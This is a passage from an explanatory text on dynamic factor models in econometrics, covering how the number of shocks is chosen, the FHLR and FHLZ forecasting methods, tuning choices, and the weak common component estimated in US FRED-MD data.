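The last row is a counterexample from Gersing and colleagues to the usual assumption that $r$ is at least as large as $q$. It extends the earlier two-series example. In any month, every series in the panel carries a different month's shock, so no two series are correlated and all eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the common components equal one. Their spectral density matrix has one eigenvalue equal to $n$ and the rest equal to zero. The panel requires delays of unlimited length. Gersing and colleagues call it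 peculiar and accept that $r \ge q$ is reasonable for real data.

The opposite extreme is a panel in which no series is correlated with its own past or with the past of any other series. Its spectral density matrix is the same at every frequency and equals the covariance matrix. Then $q = r$ and the static and dynamic splits coincide, so the dynamic model adds nothing. Gersing and colleagues consider such a panel extremely unlikely in practice.

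### A shock that fades at a different rate in every series

Stacking fails in the fourth row of the table, which is the earlier example from Forni and colleagues. In that example, series $i$ loads on lag $k$ of a single shock with coefficient $c_id_i^k$, where $d_i$ is uniformly distributed between −0.8 and 0.8. Across the panel, the loadings on one lag are not a linear combination of the loadings on finitely many other lags, so every lag counts as a separate factor and $r$ is infinite.

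Hallin and Lippi use a nearly identical example to argue that the static model's restrictions seem harmless but aren't. In *Dynamic Factor Models with Infinite-Dimensional Factor Space* (2012), Forni, Hallin and colleagues call the assumption of finitely many static factors "extremely restrictive and potentially quite harmful".

To see how much a finite static model would lose in this example, suppose that $c_i$ is independent of $d_i$ and has a mean square of one. On average over the series, lag $k$ then contributes a variance of

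$$E[c_i^2d_i^{2k}] = \frac{1}{1.6}\int_{-0.8}^{0.8}z^{2k}\,dz = \frac{0.64^k}{2k+1}.$$

| Lag | Variance contributed | Cumulative share of the common variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.213 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.082 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.037 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.019 | 98% |
| All lags | 1.373 | 100% |

A static model with only $u_t$, $u_{t-1}$ and $u_{t-2}$ as factors is wrong, yet it captures about 94 per cent of the common variance on average. The share varies with the fading rate. It is 99.9 per cent for a series with $d_i = 0.3$, but only 74 per cent for one with $d_i = 0.8$.

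Principal components do even better, because each factor can combine many lags. In a very large panel of this kind, the best single factor captures 77 per cent of the common variance, the best two 96 per cent and the best three 99 per cent. Even for a series with $d_i = 0.8$, the best three factors capture about 96 per cent.

The remaining factors are pervasive in theory but would be almost impossible to detect. In a panel of 115 series whose common components account for half of the total variance, the fourth factor would contribute an eigenvalue of only about 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 that uncorrelated idiosyncratic components of equal variance would have. Hallin and Lippi defended a finite $q$ by arguing that the theory only has to approximate the panel at hand, and in this example the same argument supports a small $r$.

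The result depends on how slowly the shock fades. If $d_i$ ranges from −0.95 to 0.95, the first three lags capture only 76 per cent of the common variance. Additional shocks also require more static factors, since each shock has its own lags. The example therefore shows only that an infinite $r$ is sometimes harmless for the static model. Forni and colleagues knew of no test for whether a panel has finitely many static factors, so they judged the two models by their forecasts.

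### Choosing the number of shocks

Forecasters have to estimate the number of shocks, $q$, from the data. The original 2000 article on the dynamic model offered only a rule of thumb based on which sample eigenvalues seem to grow as series are added. Bai and Ng later proposed a criterion that derives $q$ from the static factors, but it works only when the dynamic factors and their lags can be stacked into a finite number $r$ of static factors. The standard method, from Hallin and Liška's *The Generalized Dynamic Factor Model: Determining the Number of Factors* (2005), does not require a finite $r$.

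The first step is to estimate the spectral density matrix. The sample autocovariances become unreliable at long lags, so Hallin and Liška use only those up to lag $M$ and give the longer ones less weight. They then compute the eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_i(\theta)$ on a grid of $2M+1$ frequencies and average each eigenvalue over the grid. In the logarithmic version of the criterion, the estimate of $q$ is the $k$ that minimises

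$$IC(k) = \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\operatorname{average}_{\theta}\,\hat\lambda_i(\theta)\right) + k\,c\,p(n,T).$$

Apart from a constant factor, the expression in brackets is the variance per series that $k$ shocks leave unexplained. The second term is a penalty for each shock, where $c$ is a positive constant that the user can vary. One of the penalties they propose is

$$p(n,T) = \frac{\ln m}{m}, \qquad m = \min\left(n,\; M^2,\; \sqrt{T/M}\right).$$

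As in Bai and Ng's criterion for $r$, the penalty has to shrink as the panel grows, but more slowly than the estimation error in the eigenvalues. The proof also assumes that the diverging eigenvalues grow in proportion to $n$.

For 115 series and 120 months, one of their rules for $M$ gives five lags, so $m$ is 4.9 and $p$ is 0.32. With $c = 1$, an additional shock must reduce the unexplained variance by 28 per cent to be included, compared with 8 per cent for an additional static factor in a panel of this size. The dynamic threshold is higher because a spectral density matrix is much harder to estimate than a covariance matrix.

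To set $c$, Hallin and Liška look for a value that gives the same $q$ in subpanels of different sizes, the approach that Alessi and colleagues later borrowed for the static model. Hallin and Liška illustrate the search with a simulated panel of 150 series and 120 months. Two shocks drive it, with fading rates between −0.8 and 0.8, so no finite number of static factors would be correct. They applied the criterion to 42 subpanels, from 90 series and 70 months up to the full panel. The estimates agreed across all of them in four ranges of $c$:

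| Value of $c$ | Estimated number of shocks |
|---|---|
| up to 0.26 | 19 |
| 0.39 to 0.95 | 2 |
| 1.06 to 1.12 | 1 |
| 1.20 to 2.00 | 0 |

In the lowest stable range of $c$, the penalty is so weak that every subpanel gives 19, the highest number allowed. Hallin and Liška therefore use the next stable range, which gives the correct answer of two. As $c$ increases further, the penalty removes first one true shock and then the other. If a panel has no common shocks, there are only two stable ranges, and the second gives zero.

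As in the static case, the result can depend on the order of the series. If a data file lists prices last, for example, the smaller subpanels contain no prices, so a shock that mainly affects prices appears only in the largest ones. Hallin and Liška suggest shuffling the series once before starting. Barigozzi and Hallin average the eigenvalues for each subpanel size over several random orders, then apply the criterion to the averages, which usually stabilize after a few orders.

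Hallin and Liška report that the method performed very well in simulations with one, two or three shocks, even in panels as small as 70 series and 60 months. Three shocks were harder to identify than one. They also applied the method to 62 quarterly series from euro-area countries between 1995 and early 2005 and found a single common shock. Because that panel covers only 40 quarters, they estimated the spectral density matrix using autocovariances up to a lag of just three quarters.

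*On the determination of the number of factors using information criteria* argues that this tuning procedure replaces one arbitrary choice with several others, which complicate its use. The user has to choose the subpanels, the maximum number of shocks and the number of lags $M$, among other things. An R implementation described on RDocumentation sets $M$ to 11 by default for 120 months of data, whereas Hallin and Liška's rules give five or seven. It also returns six estimates of $q$, one for each version of the criterion, and these need not agree.

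Barigozzi and Hallin warn that in finite panels, both this method and those based on gaps between eigenvalues often underestimate $q$ because they miss shocks whose eigenvalues grow slowly as series are added. Like an omitted static factor, a missed shock ends up in the idiosyncratic components, which is another reason to forecast those components too.

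## Forecasting with the dynamic model without future data

In the panel of early and late series, the weighted sum that best reveals the shock of month $t$ uses the late series' values from month $t+1$. Those values are available when studying the past, but a forecaster in the final month $T$ does not yet have data for month $T+1$. Two main methods avoid this problem. FHLR, the 2005 method of Forni, Hallin, Lippi and Reichlin, uses the dynamic model to estimate covariances and then forecasts with a finite number of static factors. FHLZ, which Forni, Hallin and Lippi developed with Paolo Zaffaroni in articles published in 2015 and 2017, uses the dynamic model throughout.

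### Dynamic principal components at the end of the sample

The original estimator, from 2000, uses dynamic principal components, a technique from the statistician David Brillinger. At each frequency, it takes the eigenvectors of the spectral density matrix that belong to the $q$ largest eigenvalues. An inverse Fourier transform across frequencies turns these eigenvectors into filters that weight every series at every lead and lag. Applying the filters to the panel produces $q$ new series, the dynamic principal components. The estimated common component of each original series is its best linear prediction from the past, present and future values of these $q$ series.

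With 50 early and 50 late series, the only dynamic principal component, $\psi_t$, is the weighted sum from the earlier example, which equals $5u_t$ plus a small remainder. The estimated common component is $0.1\psi_t$ for an early series and $0.1\psi_{t-1}$ for a late one. In month $T$, the late series' half of $\psi_T$ is not yet available. If the forecaster sets the missing values to zero, the sum contains $2.5u_T$ instead of $5u_T$. The estimate for an early series in month $T$ and the forecast for a late series in month $T+1$ are both $0.1\psi_T$, so both are half the correct size.

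Here the forecaster could double the remaining weights. In real panels the filters extend over many months in both directions, and no such simple correction exists. In their article on FHLR, Forni and colleagues concluded that the original estimator was good for covariances and for past values of the common component, but not for its latest values or for prediction. Barigozzi and Hallin (2024) also call the estimator unsuitable for forecasting.

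### FHLR: dynamic covariances, static factors

A covariance is an average over the whole sample, so a few missing values at the end hardly affect it. FHLR therefore uses the dynamic technique only for covariances and builds the forecast from values observed in month $T$:

1. Estimate the spectral density matrix, as in the method for choosing $q$.
2. At each frequency, form the common part from the $q$ largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, and assign the rest to the idiosyncratic part.
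3. Transform both parts back from frequencies to lags. This gives the autocovariance matrices $\hat\Gamma^\chi_k$ of the common components and $\hat\Gamma^\xi_k$ of the idiosyncratic components.
4. Find the $r$ weighted sums of the series in the same month with the highest ratios of common to idiosyncratic variance. Their weights solve the generalised eigenvalue problem
$$\hat\Gamma^\chi_0 w = \nu\,\hat\Gamma^\xi_0 w,$$
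where $\nu$ is the ratio. The sums are the generalised principal components.
5. Collect the weights in a matrix $W$ and predict the common components from the sums:
$$\hat\chi_{T+h} = \hat\Gamma^\chi_h W\,(W'\hat\Gamma_0W)^{-1}\,W'\mathbf{x}_T.$$
6. Forecast each idiosyncratic component from its own past and add the result.

Step 4 gives more weight to series with a high common share. Suppose a single factor accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in half of 100 series and 20 per cent in the other half, and the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated. Ordinary principal components give the first half about twice the weight of the second, while generalised principal components give it eight times. If the factor has a variance of one, this reduces the error variance of the estimated factor by about a quarter, from 0.0064 to 0.0047. In a panel of this size, however, the error was already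 too small to matter much for a forecast.

If the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated, step 4 is equivalent to dividing each series by the standard deviation of its idiosyncratic component and then computing ordinary principal components. The full matrix $\hat\Gamma^\xi_0$ is hard to estimate. For 115 series it contains 6,555 different covariances, and in a short sample many of the estimates will be large by chance. In simulations by Forni and colleagues, setting all these covariances to zero improved forecasts when the panel had many series relative to its length, even if some of the true covariances were not zero. They explain that the errors from estimating the covariances grow with the square of the number of series, while the error from ignoring them grows only in proportion to that number.

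Steps 2 and 3 improve the estimated covariances when series respond at different times. Forni and colleagues consider a panel of 50 early and 50 late series, each with a common variance and an idiosyncratic variance of one. Even when the panel's covariance matrix is known exactly, the static method overstates the common variances by 2 per cent because it averages each group separately. The dynamic method aligns the groups and averages all 100 series, which reduces the error to 1 per cent.

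Part of this advantage disappears in the forecast, because step 4 can combine only values from the same month. In a similar calculation with 20 series, the two-sided estimator's error variance for the common component was about half that of ordinary principal components, but FHLR lost much of that gain.

Forni and colleagues prove that the FHLR forecast of the common component still converges to the best forecast if almost any well-behaved matrix replaces $\hat\Gamma^\xi_0$ in step 4. The identity matrix is one such choice and turns the generalised principal components into ordinary ones. SW and FHLR therefore have the same limit under the assumptions of that proof, and FHLR can outperform SW only by estimating the limit more accurately in a finite panel.

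Those assumptions include a finite number of static factors, because FHLR limits how many lags of the common factors each series can load on. The article's title nevertheless calls the model a generalised dynamic factor model, and forecast comparisons often use FHLR as the dynamic competitor. In their 2018 comparison, Forni and colleagues class FHLR as a static method that works in the frequency domain. Comparing FHLR with SW therefore tests two ways of estimating the static model. If the panel has infinitely many static factors, both methods are misspecified.

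The forecasting step also has two versions. The 2018 comparison replaces the projection in step 5 with SW's regression, using the generalised principal components as factors alongside the target's own past. This version differs from SW only in how the factors weight the series.

### One more series than there are shocks

FHLZ avoids the assumption of finitely many static factors by using a property of small groups of series. Suppose a single shock drives the common components of building permits and construction payrolls:

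$$\chi_{1t} = u_t + 0.5u_{t-1} \;\text{ (permits)}, \qquad \chi_{2t} = 0.5u_t + u_{t-1} \;\text{ (payrolls)}.$$

No finite history of permits alone reveals the latest shock exactly. Each month adds one equation but also one unknown, so $k$ months give $k$ equations in $k+1$ shocks. Payrolls alone would not reveal it even with an infinite history, because they load the older shock more heavily than the new one. Together, the two series give $2k$ equations in $k+1$ shocks, so a single month is enough:

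$$u_t = \frac{\chi_{1t} - 0.5\chi_{2t}}{0.75}.$$

Using this formula to replace last month's shock in the two definitions gives a vector autoregression with one lag:

$$\chi_{1t} = \tfrac{2}{3}\chi_{1,t-1} - \tfrac{1}{3}\chi_{2,t-1} + u_t, \qquad \chi_{2t} = \tfrac{4}{3}\chi_{1,t-1} - \tfrac{2}{3}\chi_{2,t-1} + 0.5u_t.$$

It needs neither future values nor a long run of past values. *Inferential Theory for Generalized Dynamic Factor Models* (Barigozzi, Hallin and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of this example.

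The same counting works for more shocks. If $q$ shocks each act for $s$ months after the first, then $k$ months of $q+1$ series give $k(q+1)$ equations in $q(k+s)$ unknown shocks. There are at least as many equations as unknowns once $k$ reaches $qs$. Brian Anderson and Manfred Deistler proved a more general result in 2008, and Forni and colleagues used it to derive one-sided representations of the dynamic model.

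The result covers filters that are ratios of two polynomials in $L$, including autoregressive filters whose effects never end. A group with more series than shocks then has a finite autoregression, unless the coefficients satisfy special equalities. If the polynomials have degrees $s_1$ and $s_2$, the autoregression needs at most $qs_1 + q^2s_2$ lags.

The property also holds in the earlier example of a shock that fades at a different rate $d_i$ in every series. Subtracting $d_i$ times last month's value from each series gives

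$$x_{it} - d_ix_{i,t-1} = c_iu_t + \xi_{it} - d_i\xi_{i,t-1}.$$

The original panel has infinitely many static factors, but the filtered panel has only one.

### From blocks to a forecast

The estimation procedure that Forni and colleagues analysed in 2017 begins with the same covariance estimates as FHLR. The steps leading to a forecast are:

1. Estimate the autocovariances $\hat\Gamma^\chi_k$ of the common components, as in FHLR's steps 1 to 3.
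2. Divide the series into blocks of $q+1$ and fit a small vector autoregression to each block from these autocovariances. With one lag, the coefficient matrix for a block is $\hat A = \hat\Gamma^\chi_1(\hat\Gamma^\chi_0)^{-1}$, where both matrices contain only the series in that block.
3. Apply the autoregressions to the observed series. With one lag, the filtered data are $\mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{x}_t - \hat A\mathbf{x}_{t-1}$. Apart from estimation error,
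$$\mathbf{z}_t = Ru_t + \text{filtered idiosyncratic components},$$
which is a static model with $q$ factors.
4. Use the first $q$ ordinary principal components of the filtered data as estimates of the shocks, and estimate their loadings $R$.
5. Invert the autoregressions to obtain each series' response $B_k$ to a shock $k$ months earlier, and forecast the common components:
$$\hat\chi_{T+h} = \hat B_h\hat u_T + \hat B_{h+1}\hat u_{T-1} + \dots$$
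6. Subtract the estimated common component from each series, forecast the remainder with a univariate model, and add the two forecasts.
7. Repeat the procedure with the series in different random orders and average the results.

Dividing the panel into blocks keeps the number of coefficients manageable. With 115 series and three shocks, the panel has 27 blocks of four series and a last block of seven. With one lag, the block autoregressions have 481 coefficients in total, compared with 13,225 for an autoregression on the whole panel.

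Applied to permits and payrolls, step 2 uses the covariance matrices

$$\Gamma^\chi_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 1\\ 1 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma^\chi_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.25\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which give exactly the coefficients derived above. The covariances must be those of the common components. Suppose each series also has an uncorrelated white-noise idiosyncratic component with variance one. Fitting the autoregression to the observed series would then give coefficients of 0.22 and 0.02 for permits instead of 0.67 and −0.33. The filter would leave some of last month's shock in the data, and the filtered data would no longer have a single factor. This is why FHLZ needs the spectral step even though its forecasts use only present and past values.

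The filtered permits contain $u_t$, but filtering raises their idiosyncratic variance from 1 to 1.56. For payrolls, it raises the variance to 3.22, and the loading on the shock is only 0.5. The method therefore still depends on averaging over many series. With 50 such pairs and known autoregressions, the first principal component recovers the shock with an error variance of about 0.045, compared with a shock variance of one.

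If the estimated shock in month $T$ is −2, the responses in step 5 imply a forecast of −1 for permits and −2 for payrolls next month, before adding the idiosyncratic forecasts. For later months the common component's forecast is zero, because the shock has no further effect. Unlike SW, FHLZ thus uses one set of estimates to forecast all horizons. To forecast average growth over six months, Forni and colleagues average the six monthly forecasts.

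### Why the order of the series matters

The order of the columns in a data file determines which series share a block, even though it has no economic meaning. Suppose permits share a block with house sales, whose common component is $u_t + 0.6u_{t-1}$. The two series have almost the same pattern of delays, so separating the current shock from the previous one requires large weights of opposite sign. The coefficients in the equation for permits are now 3 and −2.5, and filtering raises the idiosyncratic variance of permits to 16.25, ten times its value when permits shared a block with payrolls. Small errors in the estimated covariances also have larger effects, because the matrix inverted in step 2 is almost singular.

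Averaging over orderings keeps any series from depending on a single partner. All orderings are equally legitimate, and averaging estimates from several of them reduces the error that comes from choosing one arbitrarily. There are far too many orderings to use them all, but Barigozzi and colleagues report that a few are enough for stable averages. They average the estimated shocks, which requires aligning the signs first because the data do not determine the sign of a shock. Averaging forecasts does not require this step.

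Averaging over orderings does not help when most possible blocks are bad. The panel of early and late series is one of the exceptional cases the theorem excludes. An early series paired with a late one reveals the current shock, but two late series reveal only the previous shock. If the forecaster extracts one principal component from the filtered data, a late series paired with another late series gets a common forecast of zero. With 50 series of each kind, a late series is paired with an early one in about half of all random orderings, so its average forecast is about half the correct size.

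Forni and colleagues regard such cases as coincidences that a general model can ignore. Real series are unlikely to have exactly equal delays, but similar delays are more plausible. Two common components that fade at rates of 0.5 and 0.6 have a correlation of 0.99, even though the theorem applies to them.

### Tuning choices and their effects

FHLR and FHLZ require choices about the spectral density matrix that SW avoids, and mistakes there affect every later step.

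| Choice | Method | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth (longest lag in the spectral estimate) | FHLR, FHLZ | Understates persistence, misses long delays | Makes the covariances noisy |
| Number of shocks, $q$ | FHLR, FHLZ | Moves a common shock into the remainder | Adds noise to the common component and enlarges FHLZ's blocks |
| Number of static factors, $r$ | FHLR | Omits some delayed responses | Adds unnecessary predictors |
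| Lags in the block autoregressions | FHLZ | Leaves past shocks in the filtered data | Makes the coefficients unstable |
| Lags of the target or its remainder | FHLR, FHLZ | Misses predictable idiosyncratic movement | Adds unnecessary coefficients |

The bandwidth is a particular problem for FHLZ. Barigozzi and colleagues use the cube root of the number of months, which is four for a 120-month sample. The simulations in the FHLR article used the square root, which is ten. Both use the Bartlett kernel, whose weights decline linearly as the lag increases. With a bandwidth of four, the weight at lag one is 0.75.

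Suppose every common component is an autoregression with coefficient 0.8. The kernel reduces the lag-one autocovariance by a quarter but leaves the variance unchanged, so fitting an autoregression with one lag gives a coefficient of 0.6. The correct six-month forecast retains 26 per cent of the current deviation from the mean ($0.8^6$), while the estimated one retains only 5 per cent ($0.6^6$). With the wider window in the FHLR article, the estimated coefficient is 0.73 and the forecast retains 15 per cent.

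FHLZ uses these shrunken autocovariances to calculate its responses, so its forecasts return to the mean too quickly. The original version of FHLR has a similar problem because its projection uses the common autocovariance at lag $h$. In the regression version of FHLR, the kernel affects only the weights in the factors, and the regression estimates persistence directly from the data. SW does not use the kernel.

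Kernels that are flatter near lag zero, such as the Parzen kernel, reduce this bias faster as the bandwidth grows. A wider window also reduces the bias, but it includes noisier autocovariances at longer lags, so no bandwidth removes both the bias and the noise in a ten-year sample.

The lag order of the block autoregressions involves a similar trade-off. With three shocks and filters with numerators and denominators of degree one, the theoretical upper limit is 12 lags. A 12-lag autoregression for a block of four series has 192 coefficients and requires inverting a 48-by-48 matrix. It also requires autocovariances up to lag 12, while Barigozzi and colleagues compute them only up to the bandwidth.

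They choose the lag order by information criteria instead, and warn that the inversion can be unstable with many lags. Siegfried Hörmann and Gilles Nisol proposed a regularised version in 2020 to stabilise it. Barigozzi and colleagues consider this important only when the order is well above one. The inverted autoregressions have infinitely many terms, and Barigozzi and colleagues keep 20 lags in their application. Dropping the rest is usually harmless because the later terms shrink geometrically.

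### How quickly the estimates improve

Forni and colleagues proved that FHLZ's estimates of the common autocovariances, the block autoregressions and the shocks converge to the true values as the panel grows in both directions. The shocks and their loadings are determined only up to the usual change of sign or rotation. With bandwidth $B$, the errors are at most of order

$$\max\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\; \sqrt{\frac{B\ln B}{T}}\right).$$

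The term $1/\sqrt n$ comes from separating the common and idiosyncratic components, and the other term from estimating the spectral density matrix. For 115 series, 120 months and a bandwidth of four, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.21. These values suggest that a longer sample would help more than additional series, but they are not forecast errors, because the theorem leaves the constants in front of them unspecified.

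Longer samples, however, reduce the spectral error slowly, because the bandwidth has to increase with the sample to capture longer delays. If the bandwidth grows with the cube root of $T$, halving the error takes about eight times as many months, compared with four times as many for a covariance matrix, whose error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The dynamic model's generality therefore increases estimation error in short samples, even when the model is correct.

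Barigozzi and colleagues went beyond consistency and showed that, in large panels, the errors in the estimated shocks, responses and common components are approximately normal. Users can therefore compute standard errors and confidence intervals for these estimates. A forecast interval must be wider because it also allows for future shocks and idiosyncratic movement.

The proof is difficult mainly because the filtered data depend on estimated autoregressions. Barigozzi and colleagues therefore estimate the shocks from a subset of the filtered series that grows more slowly than the panel, which keeps the errors in the autoregressions from dominating.

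They say in their introduction that the estimators converge as fast as principal components do in the static model. But in their detailed results, the estimated shocks converge at nearly the static rate of $\sqrt n$ only when the number of series is the main limit on accuracy. When the spectral estimate is the main limit, the rate is close to $\sqrt{T/B}$, which is slower than in the static model. A panel of 115 series and 120 months is probably in the slower case, because the number of series times the bandwidth is 460, well above the number of months.

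The proofs in both articles also assume that the shocks are independent over time and have somewhat more than four finite moments, whereas the dynamic model requires only white noise. Independence excludes shocks that are large in some periods and small in others, a common pattern in financial data. The proofs further assume that the $q$ largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of series. Barigozzi and Hallin note that ordinary principal components cannot recover factors whose eigenvalues grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, and that a similar limit applies to dynamic principal components. This limit also applies to FHLZ because it starts from dynamic principal components.

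Gersing (2024) offers another way to estimate the dynamic model, using a distributed-lag approach. In 2026, Gersing and colleagues proved new convergence rates for the dynamic common component. They still recommend ordinary principal components when the dynamic common component adds little to the static one, because the dynamic estimators are more complex.

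## The common movement that the static model leaves out

Estimating the dynamic model is worth the extra work only if the static model misses something useful. In research that they began in 2023 and revised in June 2026, Gersing and colleagues isolate the movement that it misses. They write each series as the sum of three parts:

$$x_{it} = C_{it} + W_{it} + \xi_{it}.$$

Here $C_{it}$ is the static common component and $\xi_{it}$ is the idiosyncratic component of the dynamic model. The middle term, $W_{it}$, is the weak common component, which is the dynamic common component minus the static one. It comes from the common shocks, but in the static model it is part of the idiosyncratic component. For the late responder in the earlier example, $W_{it}$ is the response to last month's shock, $0.4u_{t-1}$.

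### Why the static common component is part of the dynamic one

The static split predicts each series from averages over many series in month $t$. The dynamic split uses averages over many series and many months, which include the static averages as the case where every other month has a weight of zero. The dynamic common component therefore explains at least as much of every series' variance as the static one does.

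The dynamic idiosyncratic component $\xi_{it}$ is uncorrelated with all the dynamic predictors, so it is also uncorrelated with the static ones. Predicting $x_{it}$ from the static predictors is therefore the same as predicting its dynamic common component from them. The prediction is $C_{it}$, and the error in predicting the dynamic common component is $W_{it}$. $C_{it}$ and $W_{it}$ are uncorrelated within a month, and both are uncorrelated with $\xi_{it}$ at all leads and lags. Since a panel has only one static split and one dynamic split, it has only one weak common component.

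$C_{it}$ and $W_{it}$ can be correlated across months. Some authors in the static literature assume that they are not, and Gersing and colleagues object that this assumption would force the weak common component to be zero. That is usually true, but one of their own examples is an exception. In that panel, a shock reaches series $i$ after $i-1$ months. The static common component is zero, so it is uncorrelated with everything, and the dynamic common component is entirely weak. For each series after the first, next month's common component equals this month's common component of the preceding series. Knowing these components would make a perfect forecast possible, but averages over the series in a single month contain none of this information.

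### When the static model misses nothing

The weak common component is zero in a panel with no correlation over time, where the two splits coincide. It is also zero if every separate pattern of delay is pervasive, because stacking the lags as static factors then captures the whole dynamic common component. If only a few series respond at the longest lag, the response at that lag is at least partly weak. Gersing and colleagues consider this likely in practice, since the effects of a shock tend to taper off.

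In the example of a shock that fades at a different rate in every series, the weak common component is zero even though no finite static model is correct. Every past shock still affects a large share of the series, so averages over the series in one month can reveal all the past shocks. A forecaster who extracts only three factors from that panel loses some common movement, but that movement is pervasive, so more factors would recover it in a large enough panel, which they would not do for a weak common component.

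### A worked example

Let a single common shock drive a persistent factor with variance one:

$$f_t = 0.5f_{t-1} + \text{shock}.$$

The shock then has variance 0.75. Most series in the panel are $x_{it} = f_t + \text{noise}$, but five slow series also respond to last month's factor:

$$x_{it} = f_t + f_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

The common component of a slow series has variance 3: one from each term and another one from the correlation between them. Averages over the whole panel in month $t$ reveal $f_t$ but not $f_{t-1}$, because only five series load the latter. The static model can still capture some of $f_{t-1}$, since the factor is persistent and the best prediction of $f_{t-1}$ from $f_t$ is $0.5f_t$. The split is therefore

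$$f_t + f_{t-1} = \underbrace{1.5f_t}_{\text{static, variance } 2.25} + \underbrace{(f_{t-1} - 0.5f_t)}_{\text{weak, variance } 0.75}.$$

A quarter of the common variance in the slow series is missing from the static common component. Nothing is missing in the other series. The more persistent the factor, the smaller the loss:

| Correlation of the factor with its previous value | Common variance of a slow series | Weak part | Weak share |
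|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 3.9 | 0.10 | 2.5% |

The static model also gets the timing wrong. After a shock that raises the factor by one, a slow series is higher by 1 in the same month, 1.5 in the next and 0.75 in the one after. The static common component gives 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so the peak comes a month early. With a single static factor, the responses of different series can differ only in size.

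The weak part is uncorrelated with this month's factor but has a correlation of 0.87 with last month's. The rest of the panel can therefore help predict part of what the static model treats as specific to the slow series.

### Why extra principal components do not recover it

Extracting a second principal component may not recover $f_{t-1} - 0.5f_t$, because only five series carry this movement. It contributes an eigenvalue of $5 \times 0.75 = 3.75$ to the covariance matrix, and this eigenvalue stays the same however many ordinary series join the panel.

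Noise also produces large sample eigenvalues. With 100 series and 100 months of uncorrelated noise with variance one, the largest eigenvalue is about 4. With 1,000 series and the same 100 months it is about 17, so adding series makes the weak movement harder to find. *Linear Regression with Common Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a rescaled version of this largest noise eigenvalue, called the noise edge, to bound how weak a detectable factor can be. In real data the idiosyncratic components are correlated, so the second principal component may represent just one industry.

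Even a forecaster who knew which five series were slow could not remove the noise by averaging them. After the forecaster subtracts $1.5f_t$ from each, their average contains the weak part, with variance 0.75, and noise, with variance 0.2. Adding more ordinary series does not reduce the noise variance. Onatski proved in 2012 that principal components do not converge to factors with bounded eigenvalues, and Gersing and colleagues rely on this result.

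The dynamic approach succeeds because it also uses last month's data. If the noise is uncorrelated across series and over time, averaging the 95 ordinary series in month $t-1$ estimates $f_{t-1}$ with an error variance of about 0.01. Averaging them in month $t$ estimates $f_t$, and combining the two estimates recovers the weak part with an error variance of 0.013. (SW's forecasting regression can use the same information if it includes the optional lags of the factors.) The dynamic approach works here only because the slow series are responding to a shock that has already affected the whole panel. If the five series instead shared a factor of their own, neither month's data on the other 95 would help.

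Gersing and colleagues showed principal components failing in simulations where the factor's correlation with its previous value was 0.8. Ten series loaded only on last month's factor, and all the others loaded only on this month's. They estimated the common component of one of these ten series with one, two, three, five and nine static principal components. The error did not approach zero in any of these cases as the panel grew, but it kept falling with a single dynamic principal component.

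### Estimating the weak common component

To measure the weak common component, Gersing and colleagues take the difference between two estimates:

1. Estimate the dynamic common component of every series, either with the original two-sided method or with FHLZ.
2. Find the $r$ leading eigenvectors of the estimated covariance matrix of these components, and use them to extract the static common components.
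3. Subtract the static common component of each series from its dynamic one.
4. If a few weak factors are enough to describe the differences, extract them as principal components of the series with the largest differences.

Principal components work in step 4 because the earlier steps have removed the idiosyncratic noise, apart from estimation error. Gersing and colleagues prove that the estimates converge as the number of series and the number of time periods both grow. The estimation error includes the two terms given earlier for FHLZ and a bias of order $1/B$ from the Bartlett kernel, where $B$ is the bandwidth.

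In the simulated panels with ten slow series, the weak common component of the chosen series has variance 0.36. An estimate of zero in every month would thus have a mean squared error of 0.36, which is a useful standard of comparison:

| Series × months | Error using the two-sided method | Error using FHLZ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 30 | 0.210 | 0.441 |
| 30 × 60 | 0.188 | 0.348 |
| 60 × 120 | 0.120 | 0.112 |
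| 120 × 120 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| 120 × 240 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 240 × 480 | 0.050 | 0.032 |

With 30 months of data, the FHLZ-based estimate is worse than ignoring the weak common component, and with 30 series and 60 months it is hardly better. With 120 series and 120 months, which is close to the size of the panels in many forecasting exercises, the error is about a quarter of the variance. These errors exclude both ends of each sample (the first and last eight months when there are 120), so they do not measure the estimates' accuracy in the final month, where forecasts start.

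Estimating the weak factors themselves is harder. In another simulation with two weak factors, each with variance 1, the total squared error of the FHLZ-based estimates was 3.6 with 30 series and 60 months, well above the factors' total variance of 2. With 120 series and 240 months, the error was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for the two-sided method. Gersing and colleagues attribute the FHLZ-based errors to the unstable inversion of the block autoregressions. Their criterion for the number of weak factors was correct in 50 per cent of panels with 120 series and 240 months, and in 89 per cent of panels with 240 series and 480 months.

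### How much the static model misses in US data

Gersing and colleagues applied the method to 123 FRED-MD series from January 1959 to August 2025. The usual criteria gave four common shocks and eight static factors, and the criterion for weak factors gave five. The table shows how much of each series' total variance comes from its weak common component.

| Series | Weak share of variance |
|---|---|
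| Hourly earnings in goods-producing industries | 32.9% |
| Monetary base | 30.9% |
| Number of people unemployed for less than five weeks | 20.4% |
| Consumer price inflation | 10.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 10.7% |
| One-year Treasury bill rate | 5.0% |
| Growth of industrial production | 1.2% |

The share exceeds 5 per cent in 94 of the 123 series, and it is especially large in many series on the labour market, money and credit. Gersing and colleagues also found weak common components in most series in a panel of bank stock volatilities.

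They attribute the small share for industrial production to how the index is constructed. It averages the output of many industries in the same month, and weak components disappear in such averages. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because consumer prices are also an aggregate and their weak share is nine times as large.

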